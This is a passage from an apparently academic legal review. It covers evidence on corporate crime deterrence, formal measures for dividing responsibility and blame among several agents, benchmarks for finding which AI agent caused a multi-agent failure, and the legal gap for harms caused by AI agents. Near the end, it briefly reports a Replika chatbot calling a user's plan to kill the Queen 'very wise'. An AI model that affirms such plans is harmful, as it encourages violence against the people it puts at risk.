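Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, reported a narrower analysis of 80 effects from 58 studies. Among approaches used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced corporate offending, and the results were again inconsistent. Schell-Busey and colleagues compared their recommendations to responsive regulation, John Braithwaite's proposal that agencies start with persuasion and move to heavier sanctions if a company resists. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, welcomed the number of useful studies they had found but accepted that the studies had limits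 for most of the tests in the analysis.

The research organisation 3ie, which appraises evidence reviews, has high confidence in the 2014 review and low confidence in the 2016 article. The 2014 review is therefore more reliable, although its literature search ended in the summer of 2012. In 2020, three members of the review team published a plan to update it, and 3ie lists the update as ongoing.

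### Why corporate crime is hard to count

Police can count burglaries because most victims notice and report them, but a bribe often has no victim who knows about it. Lund and Sarin (2021) point out in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* that the US government does not try to measure how much corporate crime there is. Researchers therefore often rely on the number of offences that agencies detect, which depends on how hard the agencies look.

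Suppose companies pay 1,000 bribes a year and investigators uncover 5 per cent of them, so the official figure is 50. The government then hires more investigators. Companies cut back to 700 bribes, but investigators now uncover 12 per cent, so the official figure rises to 84. Actual bribery has fallen by 30 per cent while recorded bribery has risen by 68 per cent. If the government instead stopped investigating, it would record no bribes, though companies would probably pay more of them.

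Lund and Sarin tried to avoid this problem by using three other sources: banks' reports of suspicious activity by their own insiders, customers' complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and whistleblowers' tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The numbers of reports, complaints and tips all broadly rose during the 2010s. They conclude that corporate misconduct probably increased, but accept that changes in reporting explain part of the trend.

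Changes in people's willingness or ability to report misconduct may distort the data more than Lund and Sarin suggest. Whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the SEC recovers in a successful case worth more than $1 million, and news of large awards attracts more tips. Student loan complaints jumped immediately in 2016 when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed its form to cover federal loans. Lund and Sarin also note that credit card complaints against Wells Fargo nearly doubled late that year, around the time of the scandal over accounts its staff had opened without customers' permission. They treat this as a sign that complaints track wrongdoing, but customers may have complained because the scandal was in the news.

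The one decline in Lund and Sarin's data is in mortgage complaints, which fell after July 2016 while complaints in other categories rose. Customers' growing awareness of the bureau is hard to accept as the only explanation for that pattern. Lund and Sarin think stricter supervision of mortgages may have worked, but they add that fewer borrowers may have been falling behind on their payments.

### Random inspections and publicity

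The best evidence on deterrence comes from workplace safety, for two reasons. Injuries are easier to count than crimes, because a worker can get hurt whether or not an inspector is watching. California's safety regulator also chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Inspections normally follow accidents or complaints, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an inspection from the reason for it.

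Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine told a committee of the House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings.

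Recorded injuries might also fall because workers report fewer of them. But costs fell by much more than the number of injuries, so the drop was probably not just minor injuries going unreported. The study covered one state and one kind of regulator, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen elsewhere.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the effect of a regulator publicising violations. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that broke safety rules. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, OSHA did this when the fine was at least $40,000, and sent the releases to local media and trade publications. Workplaces fined just above the threshold are probably much like those fined just below it, so Johnson could use the cutoff to estimate the effect of the publicity.

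After OSHA issued a press release about one employer's violations, other workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, and a press release might change where it inspects. Johnson addresses this problem in an appendix. The estimate is most reliable for fines near the threshold, and publicity about a much larger case could have a different effect.

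These two studies test regulation rather than rules for attributing crimes to companies. An inspector can order a factory to put a guard on a machine without deciding whose knowledge counts as the factory's. The studies are still the most relevant evidence for the pump example, because most workplace injuries are unintended. An inspector visiting the pump company in variant (a) might have noticed, before a patient died, that it had no channel for defect reports. Johnson's results also give some support to Khanna's view that civil measures can achieve much of what criminal ones do, since publicity changed conduct without a conviction.

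### The UK Bribery Act

*Bribes and Firm Value* (Zeume 2017) examines the passage of the Bribery Act 2010, a law closer to the subject of corporate guilt. If investors expected the Act to stop profitable bribery, shares in British companies that operated in corrupt countries should have fallen. Zeume measured each company's exposure by combining the locations of its subsidiaries with an index of perceived corruption. The main sample included roughly 1,100 British firms and 9,500 others, according to Zeume's summary for the Cato Institute.

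The exposed British firms lost value, while their foreign competitors in the same countries gained. In a 2013 draft, Zeume estimated that a firm operating only in the most corrupt regions lost 6.2 per cent of its value compared with one operating only in the least corrupt. British firms also opened fewer new subsidiaries in countries with a reputation for corruption, and their sales and acquisitions there fell.

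This shows that the Act changed where companies did business, which is more than most studies of corporate crime can show. But Zeume did not observe any bribes. Honest companies may also have left, fearing that a local agent would get them into trouble, and the competitors who took over the business may have kept bribing. The Act could therefore have reduced bribery by British companies without reducing corruption in the countries they left.

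Kim, Rees and Sila (2020), in *Do Anti-Bribery Laws Reduce the Cost of Equity?*, found that after the Act, shareholders required a lower return from British firms with high exposure to bribery. Those firms also improved their internal controls. A company can become a safer investment even if it loses opportunities to grow.

However, the evidence on internal improvement is mixed. *Bribes and Audit Fees* reports that auditors charged more to clients in highly corrupt environments after the Act, but the quality of financial reporting did not change. It attributes the higher fees to auditors protecting themselves against lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

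### The 2025 pause in American bribery enforcement

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening investigations and enforcement actions under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days. The order is a useful natural experiment because it surprised investors and immediately lowered the chance of punishment without making bribery a more efficient way of doing business.

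Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2025), in *Making Bribery Profitable Again?*, examined the share prices of 261 companies that had faced investigation or enforcement under the Act. They predicted each company's returns from those of large American firms that had never been targets. On the day of the order, the former targets' returns were 0.69 percentage points higher than predicted. The average gain was about $160 million, slightly more than the average penalty under the Act, and the total was about $39 billion.

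The order had no detectable effect on 236 similar multinationals that had never been targets. If investors had only expected all international companies to save on compliance, those firms should have gained too. The effect was much larger for the twelve companies with a known investigation still open, whose extra returns reached 4.2 percentage points by the end of the week.

Crippa and colleagues conclude that investors expected corrupt business to become less risky and more profitable. That is probably part of the explanation, but a company with a record also has more to gain from the pause even if it has stopped bribing, because prosecutors are more likely to investigate it again and a defense is expensive even for an innocent company. They also estimate that the average former target was worth an extra $6.5 billion more than a month later. This is about forty times the first-day gain,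 but other news had much longer to affect the comparison, so the one-day estimate is more convincing.

The study measures what investors expected and cannot show whether companies paid more bribes. Any bribes companies paid during the pause may take years to come to light. The pause ended in June 2025, when the Justice Department issued new guidelines. In *Making Sense of the Pause, Reset and Emergent Risk in FCPA Enforcement*, Anderson, Meshulam and Ullal describe enforcement since then as active but less predictable.

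An earlier change in enforcement gives more direct evidence about conduct. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI shifted its attention towards counterterrorism. White-collar crime then increased significantly, according to a 2021 study by Nguyen cited in Shirley (2023). Fewer investigators would normally record fewer offences, so the counting problem is unlikely to explain the increase.

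Both cases suggest that the chance of punishment matters for deterrence. They provide little evidence about the effect of legal doctrine, because enforcement changed while the rules for holding a company guilty stayed the same.

### Fines and reputation

A company caught breaking the law may lose customers and be charged more by lenders, on top of any fine. Economists treat any fall in the company's value beyond what fines and damages explain as reputational loss. If that loss is large, the prospect of being caught could be a strong deterrent even when the fine is modest.

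The expected penalty for foreign bribery doesn't seem large enough to deter companies. Kim and colleagues report a 2017 estimate by Jonathan Karpoff and co-authors that projects involving bribes remained profitable after accounting for expected financial and reputational costs. They also cite an estimate that the average firm gains $11 for each dollar it pays in bribes. The weak point in any such estimate is the probability of getting caught, because nobody knows how many bribes go undetected.

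Prosecution seems to worry investors only briefly. According to Lund and Sarin, a company's share price generally falls when prosecutors file charges, but soon recovers and tends to rise when the fine is announced, presumably because investors had feared something worse. By contrast, Crippa and colleagues found that analysts' measures of reputational risk were about 28 per cent higher for past targets of bribery enforcement than for comparable firms, and that the difference lasted several years.

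Conviction also destroys companies less often than the collapse of Arthur Andersen suggests. Shirley cites Markoff's finding that no public company convicted between 2001 and 2010 went out of business because of the conviction, although some prosecuted companies later closed or merged. Prosecutors may therefore have been too cautious about convicting large firms, though they chose which companies to convict and may have spared the ones most likely to collapse.

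### Repeat offending after settlements

Lund and Sarin used data compiled by the law professor Brandon Garrett to follow public companies that federal prosecutors pursued between 2001 and 2018. After combining cases about the same misconduct, they had 348 cases against 272 parent companies, and 51 of those companies were repeat offenders. The share of cases involving repeat offenders rose from 7 per cent in 2010 to 28 per cent in 2011 and 50 per cent in 2015.

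Some of these companies settled repeatedly. HSBC settled over money laundering in 2012. The year after that agreement expired, it made another over fraud in currency trading, and in 2019, while the second was still in force, it made a third over helping American clients evade tax.

Repeat offenders paid an average of $256 million, against $122 million for companies with one case. But repeat offenders were much bigger, so their penalties averaged only 0.22 per cent of their assets, compared with 16.84 per cent for companies with one case. Lund and Sarin argue that fines on large companies are too small to deter them.

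They may be right, but these figures don't establish it. A company with 300,000 employees will have more offences than one with 300 even if its staff are equally honest. Repeat cases also become more likely as a study goes on, because there are more earlier years in which to find a previous offence, although this doesn't easily explain the sudden jump in 2011. A few very small companies with enormous fines could account for much of the 16.84 per cent average.

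Lund and Sarin recommend more penalties for guilty individuals, including executives who facilitate crimes. Garrett found that prosecutors charged individuals in only 34 per cent of the settlements reached between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutions of companies declined and fines grew over the same period, so the trends cannot show which change mattered. This evidence therefore doesn't test the case for punishing individuals, which may well be strong.

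Critics often blame repeat offending by companies on deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements. *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019), by the campaign group Public Citizen, argues that these agreements do not prevent companies from breaking the law again. Its examples show that the agreements sometimes fail, but showing that convictions work better would require comparing companies that received agreements with similar companies that pleaded guilty.

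Shirley used 212 settlements by American public companies to compare their conduct before and after their first settlement. After adjusting for other differences, Shirley found that companies with agreements were less likely to face prosecution again, while companies that pleaded guilty showed no similar improvement. Those with agreements were also less likely to face SEC action over their accounts. Without the adjustment, the data seems to support the critics, because most repeat offenders had settled by agreement.

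However, companies with agreements became more likely to break federal, state and local regulations. Shirley's data did not include the dates of those violations, so the study assumed each occurred two years before its case ended. If many happened earlier, some violations that seem to follow an agreement actually came before it.

Prosecutors also choose which companies get an agreement, and they may choose those already reforming, so Shirley describes the results as associations. The results still matter for the dispute between Friedman and Khanna because they give no clear sign that a formal conviction deters a company more than a settlement without one. They don't affect Friedman's argument about condemnation, which doesn't depend on deterrence.

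A conviction doesn't guarantee reform. *The Cost of Doing Business* (Lund and Sarin, 2020) describes the case of PG&E, which a jury convicted over the San Bruno pipeline explosion. The court fined the company $3 million, the most the law allowed, and put it on probation for five years with a monitor. Less than two years later, in 2018, equipment the company had long neglected started the deadliest wildfire in California's history. Neither the conviction nor the monitor had led the company to fix the equipment in time.

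### Monitors and compliance programmes

Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, studied 193 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements with listed companies from 2001 to 2019, about a third of which required a monitor. While the monitor was on site, a company committed 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations than companies with agreements but no monitor, or 8 to 12 fewer for the average firm.

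After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level. How executives talked about ethics and compliance when answering questions on investor calls also improved during the monitor's stay, but that improvement didn't last either.

Prosecutors tend to assign monitors after more serious offences and less often when a company has reported itself, so Gallo and colleagues compared companies with similar agreements and records. They also checked whether regulators left monitored companies alone, and found no drop in inspections while a monitor was present among companies subject to environmental inspections. The timing is the strongest evidence that monitors matter, because a permanent difference between monitored and unmonitored companies would not disappear when the monitor left.

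Monitors are also expensive. The direct cost was about 2 per cent of net income, and monitored companies innovated less, as measured by patents, even after the monitor had left. This gives some support to the Justice Department's recent preference for using fewer monitors. But more experienced monitors and longer stays were associated with more lasting changes in attitudes, so a few long appointments might achieve more than many short ones.

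A company's own compliance programme is harder to evaluate, because researchers cannot judge it simply by counting the offences that come to light. Crippa and colleagues report that more than 40 per cent of foreign bribery actions were followed by another against the same company within ten years. They suggest this is partly because the compliance and monitoring programmes that companies often adopt after a first case uncover evidence of new violations. A good programme could therefore make a company look worse than a competitor that never checks. The same effect makes monitoring risky for companies in Arlen and Kraakman's model.

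Spending is also a poor measure of deterrence. Walmart estimated that it had spent more than $900 million on investigations and better compliance in connection with its 2019 bribery settlement, according to Shirley. That spending shows how seriously a company can take an investigation, but not how many bribes it prevented.

### Whether the choice of doctrine matters

None of these studies compares one attribution rule with another. Simpson and colleagues grouped interventions into laws, punishment, regulatory policy, non-punitive sanctions, other sanctions and combinations. A study of whether collective knowledge deters companies better than respondeat superior would need much narrower categories.

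The research on the Bribery Act comes closest to testing whether corporate liability deters, because the Act created the offence of failing to prevent bribery. But the Act also rewrote the bribery offences for individuals and applied to foreign companies doing business in Britain. Zeume and other researchers measured the effect of the whole Act, so there is no way to tell how much of it came from the new rule for companies.

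The arguments about incentives in earlier sections rest mainly on theory, though the choice of doctrine may still have an effect. Arlen and Kraakman show that strict liability can discourage a company from monitoring its staff, but we can't tell from these studies how many companies it has discouraged. The same is true of Diamantis's concern that an unlimited collective knowledge rule would make companies spend too much on gathering information. Lawmakers choosing between these rules should give more weight to whether a rule convicts the right companies, which they can judge by working through cases, and less to confident predictions about deterrence.

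Doctrine may have only a small effect on deterrence. Lund and Sarin report that only twelve corporations were convicted after a trial in the United States between 2006 and 2019. Most companies negotiate, and a broader rule mainly strengthens prosecutors' position when they do. Few engineers or sales managers will know which rule applies to their employer, so a change in doctrine would have to reach them through new procedures, training or pay. If prosecutors rarely use a rule, as with Australia's culture provisions, companies have little reason to make those changes.

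Britain's new fraud offence may allow a better test. Section 199 covers only large organisations, so researchers could compare companies just above the size threshold with those just below it, much as Johnson did with OSHA's fines. They would still need a measure of fraud that doesn't depend on how hard investigators look. Some smaller companies may adopt fraud-prevention procedures because their larger customers insist on them, which would make the offence seem less effective than it was.

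## Calculating each agent's share of responsibility

Several people, companies or AI agents can contribute very unequally to the same harm. Braham and van Hees asked whether anyone was responsible for such a harm. Computer scientists have tried to calculate how responsible each contributor was, and engineers now use similar ideas to identify which AI agent made a system fail. These numbers measure something narrower than culpability, which limits how far a court could use them to divide blame.

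### Degree of responsibility

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test has an odd implication when Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. Any one voter could have switched sides without changing the outcome, so no single vote passes the test, and it seems that no voter caused Mr B's win.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern count an act as a cause, roughly, if the outcome would have depended on it after some set of changes to the circumstances, such as how other people voted. The act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. An act that isn't a cause has a degree of zero.

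In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch, making the score 6–5, before one voter could change the result alone. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six people in the majority could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted for Mr G have a degree of 0.

These degrees add up to 6 in the close vote and to slightly less than 2 in the landslide, rather than to 1, so a judge could not divide damages simply by multiplying the total by each person's degree. A degree measures how close an act came to deciding the outcome, and Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

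The formula also reduces everyone's responsibility when more people than necessary join in a wrong. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle together, and either rock would have broken it, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it took both rocks, each has a degree of 1. So the excuse that Thompson rejected, that someone else would have done it anyway, reduces a person's responsibility but doesn't eliminate it. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law is often stricter, letting the bottle's owner recover its full value from Suzy if Billy can't pay.

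The formula seems too crude in other cases as well. A voter who decides a 100–99 election has the same degree of responsibility as the only voter in a 1–0 election. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses under the combined weight, both have the same degree, though most people would blame the first person more. Weighting each act would solve this, but someone has to choose the weights. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions 1/2<sup>k</sup> as an alternative. Each voter in the landslide would then have a degree of 1/32 instead of 1/6.

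### Responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for a separate measure that depends on what a person believed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and no marksman knows which rifle he has. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the rifles, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

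To calculate a person's degree of blame, we list the situations they thought possible before acting, work out their degree of responsibility in each one, and average the results, weighted by how likely they thought each situation was. A doctor who gives a patient a drug that kills them may be fully responsible for the death. But if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, the degree of blame is 0.

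A lawyer could reply that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have known about it. If we repeat the calculation with the beliefs the doctor should have had, the degree of blame is high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so a court would still have to decide whether to use these or the doctor's actual beliefs. This choice resembles the one between negligence and recklessness in criminal law.

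### Dividing a group's blame

Measures of blameworthiness based on individual beliefs work poorly for groups. Suppose a hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each concludes that holding back would achieve nothing. They all overfish, and the fish die out. Each fisherman predicted correctly, and his blameworthiness under these measures is close to 0.

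Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss this problem in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They observe that the fishermen as a collective have a blameworthiness close to 1, because together they could have saved the fish, but they leave open how to divide it. Their measure for one person, as Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, present it, is:

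blameworthiness = reduction in the probability of harm × (N − extra cost) / N

The reduction is how much less likely the person believed the harm would have been if they had acted differently. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost them, including effort and danger. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the smaller it is, the more a given cost excuses the person. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the highest figure.

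Friedenberg and Halpern extend this to groups by asking what the members could have achieved by coordinating, and how hard it would have been to coordinate. The fishermen are very blameworthy as a group if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, but hardly blameworthy if no two of them spoke the same language.

In a smaller example, three neighbours stay indoors while a river rises, although any two of them could have closed the floodgate. Anyone who went out alone would have had a 5 per cent chance of closing it, with help from a passer-by. Going out takes each person 5 units of effort, arranging it takes none, and N is 100.

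- **One neighbour:** 0.05 × 95/100, or about 0.05.
- **Any two neighbours:** 1 × 90/100 = 0.9.
- **All three:** also 0.9, because two would have been enough.

The group is therefore very blameworthy, though each neighbour alone is barely so. To divide the 0.9, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing gains or costs. The method adds the neighbours to the group one at a time. The first raises the group's blameworthiness from 0 to about 0.05, the second raises it to 0.9 and the third adds nothing. Each neighbour's share is the average of what they add over every possible order. Since each is equally likely to come first, second or third, everyone gets 0.3, about six times what they would have alone.

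The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies three conditions:

1. **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the group's blameworthiness.
2. **Symmetry.** Renaming the members makes no difference.
3. **Strong monotonicity.** If someone adds at least as much to every possible group in one case as in another, their share is at least as large.

The most controversial condition is efficiency, which requires the calculation to divide all of a group's blame among its members. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that we cannot always divide a group's responsibility this way, just as we cannot say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. If he is right, a calculation that meets this condition will sometimes assign people blame that belongs only to the group. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that Cooper would probably reject efficiency, but they don't argue against him.

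The shares also depend heavily on beliefs and costs. In another of their examples, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote against it. Given one opponent's beliefs about how much social pressure would have swayed her colleagues, the committee's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and her share is about 0.073. If the cost to her of switching her vote were a quarter as large, her share would be about 0.120, but the committee's blameworthiness would not change. A member with the same beliefs who voted for the bill still has a share of about 0.022, presumably because she could have put more pressure on the others.

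### When agents act in sequence

Friedenberg and Halpern assume that each agent acts only once. AI agents that work together usually take many steps, and each step changes the choices the others face. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, measure how far a group's expected result falls short of the best it could have achieved. They then compare ways to divide that shortfall:

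- **Marginal contribution** blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone while the others carried on as before.
- **The Banzhaf index** averages what an agent adds to each possible group of the others, counting every group equally.
- **Average participation**, their own method, takes every possible subgroup, splits the improvement it could have made equally among the agents that mattered, and averages the results.

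The table applies these methods, the Shapley value and Chockler and Halpern's formula to a simple case modelled on one of their experiments. Four agents all fail to act. If enough of them had acted, the group would have avoided the whole shortfall, which we set at 1. Each figure is for one agent.

| Method | One agent needed | Two agents needed | All four needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
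| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Average participation | 1/4 | about 0.18 | about 0.02 |

When two agents are needed to prevent the shortfall, an agent's share of the blame can range from zero to a half depending on the method of calculation, even though everyone agrees about what happened. Under marginal contribution, nobody is blamed in this case, which is the same problem as in the fishermen example. When one agent is enough, the blame assigned by marginal contribution adds up to four times the shortfall.

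Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that no method of dividing blame can have four desirable properties at once. The shares should add up to the whole shortfall, agents that contribute equally should get equal shares, and an agent that could never have made a difference should get none. An agent should also never get more blame for behaving in a way that makes the group do better. The Shapley value lacks the last property. In one experiment, one agent steered and another could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under the Shapley value, the second agent could reduce its own blame by relying on a mistaken estimate of its partner's behaviour, even though the correct estimate was better for the group. Training or fining agents according to their Shapley values could therefore encourage worse behaviour.

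"On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making" treats uncertainty more as criminal law does. It defines a property called Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A method has this property if it never gives an agent extra blame just because we don't know exactly how the agents behave. In the paper's experiments, methods that used a best estimate of the agents' behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame. A Blackstone-consistent method never did, but it assigned less blame in total when less was known about the agents.

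Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, examine responsibility for one particular outcome rather than for average performance. In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is already there, and the victim survives. Under a leading definition of causation, the antidote is a cause of the survival, although the victim was never in danger. To avoid such results, the paper proposes a definition that takes more account of how each agent's choices depend on what the others have done. In simulations of a card game, correcting for such problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, with the largest total change ranging from 50 to 112 per cent depending on the method.

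### Finding the agent that failed

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect the problem of many hands to make accountability hard to trace in large systems of AI agents. Engineers already face a version of this problem when they have to read a long log to find out why a team of agents got a task wrong.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can name the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

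Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures. Each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels, and they sometimes disagreed until they had discussed a case. The labels are careful judgements about what would have happened if the mistake had been corrected, because nobody corrected it and ran the system again.

The models did badly. A model that read the whole log at once named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time, but was worse than random guessing at finding the step where the decisive error occurred. A model that read one step at a time found the exact step most often, in 14.2 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer and was close to zero for the longest, which had 93 to 130 steps. The methods were better at identifying which agent made the most decisive errors across many failures. That helps engineers improve a system, but is of little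 use to a court deciding what happened in one case.

Results have since improved a great deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from earlier steps, then traces how possible errors spread. In one failure, one agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, another overlooked a film in it, and a later step gave the wrong total. The method correctly blamed the agent that overlooked the film. On Who&When, it named the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the exact step in 52.7 per cent. The same model reading the whole log at once found the step in only 17.9 per cent, so most of the gain came from the method. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also traces how errors spread, and improved on the best earlier step-level results it was compared with by 3.45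 and 4.40 percentage points on the benchmark's two parts.

DeFA did even better on 300 text cases from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where it found the exact step 80.3 per cent of the time, but simpler methods also found it about 70 per cent of the time. Each failure in this benchmark comes from one error inserted into a run, which probably makes the cause easier to find than in an ordinary failure, where several agents may have made mistakes.

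*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished log cannot show whether an event caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. An investigator should instead restore the system to the moment before the suspected error, change only that step, and run it again.

Rerunning a failure exactly is harder than it sounds. In one test, which involved no AI model, researchers saved a system in 24 different states and restored each one. When the system's tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, the restored copy behaved differently from the original in 9 of the 24 states, and when the tools failed 20 per cent of the time, it behaved differently in 20. The saved copies looked identical to the originals but left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving that position as well removed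 all the differences. For investigators to rerun a failure, a legal duty to keep logs would therefore have to cover much more than the agents' messages. Even then, exact reruns may be impossible when a model runs on its provider's servers.

### What a court could do with the numbers

All these measures depend on a causal model, a set of claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Halpern says there is not necessarily one right model. He sees this as an advantage because it focuses the argument on how the world works, which lawyers often argue about already. But small changes to the model can greatly change the results, as the pump example shows. The table gives each employee's degree of responsibility for the patient's death, assuming that the hospital would not have used the pump without the certificate.

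| Assumption | Engineer | Salesperson | Certifying officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer would have refused to sign only after hearing both facts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Either fact alone would have led the officer to investigate and refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| As in the first row, but the court ignores the possibility of refusing for no reason | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the first row, the death depended directly on the signature, whereas the engineer's silence would have mattered only if the salesperson had spoken up, and vice versa. The third row uses a refinement Halpern describes, which considers only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. The officer's refusal then becomes a reasonable possibility only if we imagine both colleagues speaking up, so k rises from 0 to 2. The officer's share goes from the largest to the smallest, although only the court's view of what is normal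 has changed.

Halpern suggests that the law can supply these standards of normality. If a seat belt meets the legal standard but breaks in an exceptionally violent crash, for example, we would blame the circumstances and not the belt. This is sensible, but it means making part of the legal judgement before the calculation. Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest decisive error, which involves a similar choice. If one person carelessly spills petrol and another maliciously sets it alight, the earliest error is the spill, but the law may treat only the second person as the cause of the fire.

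The group measure also requires us to choose whose beliefs to use, and the formula doesn't determine that choice. Friedenberg and Halpern say it isn't clear what a group's beliefs would be, so they allow us to use one member's beliefs or those society thinks reasonable. The group at the pump company has a blameworthiness close to 0 if we use the beliefs of any one of the three employees, because none of them expected a death. If we combine the engineer's knowledge with the salesperson's, it may be close to 1. Courts have disagreed about this choice in collective knowledge cases.

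In variant (a), the company had no channel for defect reports. This made it harder for the three employees to coordinate, so they are less blameworthy as a group, just as the fishermen would be excused if they had no common language. That is fair to the employees, but a court that looked only at them would find less blame in the worse-run company. It would have to include the managers, who could have built a channel, so someone must decide who belongs to the group before calculating anything.

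The numbers could be most useful in civil cases, where several firms have to share the cost of an accident and a judge must divide it. Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Ferey and Dehez, who found that the Shapley value gives reasonable results when each wrongdoer's share of the damage depends on what earlier ones did, and seems to agree with some past court decisions. A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, and it can't determine that from a share of 0.3. It also couldn't convict anyone based on a tool that identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases, though investigators could use such a tool to decide where to look first.

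An agent's share of causation also doesn't show whether it had a guilty mind. Suppose that in both variants of the pump example the engineer and the salesperson would have passed on what they knew if the company had let them. The managers who never built a channel then have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, as do those who deliberately kept the teams apart. Their degrees of blame may differ, because the second group expected that some product might hurt someone. But the degree of blame doesn't distinguish a manager who wanted to hide defects from one who saw the same risk and kept the teams apart for an honest reason, such as protecting patients' data. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definitions, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from blameworthiness.

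## Harm from several AI agents working together

The formulas for sharing out responsibility work the same way for AI agents and people, but the law treats them differently. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal with little human supervision, such as by searching the web, writing code or placing orders. It is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. As Mukherjee and Chang explain in *Operational Agency* (2026), it also cannot be a company's agent in the legal sense, because that relationship requires the consent of two persons. For much the same reason, it is not an employee or a senior manager, and courts do not recognise it as having a guilty mind.

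### Why the legal rules stall

In December 2021 a man told a chatbot on the app Replika that he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and the chatbot called the plan "very wise". Krook (2026) writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a human who gave this encouragement would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The chatbot could not be an accessory, because an accessory must intend to help or encourage the crime.

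When a company replaces an employee with software, respondeat superior has no employee's act to attribute to the company. Prosecutors in Arizona faced this problem after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. They found no basis for charging the company over what its system had done, and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Crash investigators blamed the driver's failure to watch the road, so there was reason to charge the driver, but that charge could not address how Uber had designed and tested the car.

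When a human plans a crime and gets an unwitting person to commit it, the law holds the planner guilty. Mukherjee and Chang would apply this innocent-agent rule to AI as well, so a user who tells an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account is guilty of theft. The rule doesn't help if the user asked for something lawful and the agents chose an unlawful way to do it. Krook adds that agents can now hire people for physical tasks through platforms such as RentAHuman, so a crime may also involve people who each know only about their own part.

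Diamantis warned on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that automation will increasingly protect companies from most civil and criminal liability, because the law treats a company's misconduct as the misconduct of its employees. This seems right for crimes such as fraud, but less so for corporate manslaughter, which depends on how a company manages its activities, including by replacing clerks with software.

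### The responsibility gap

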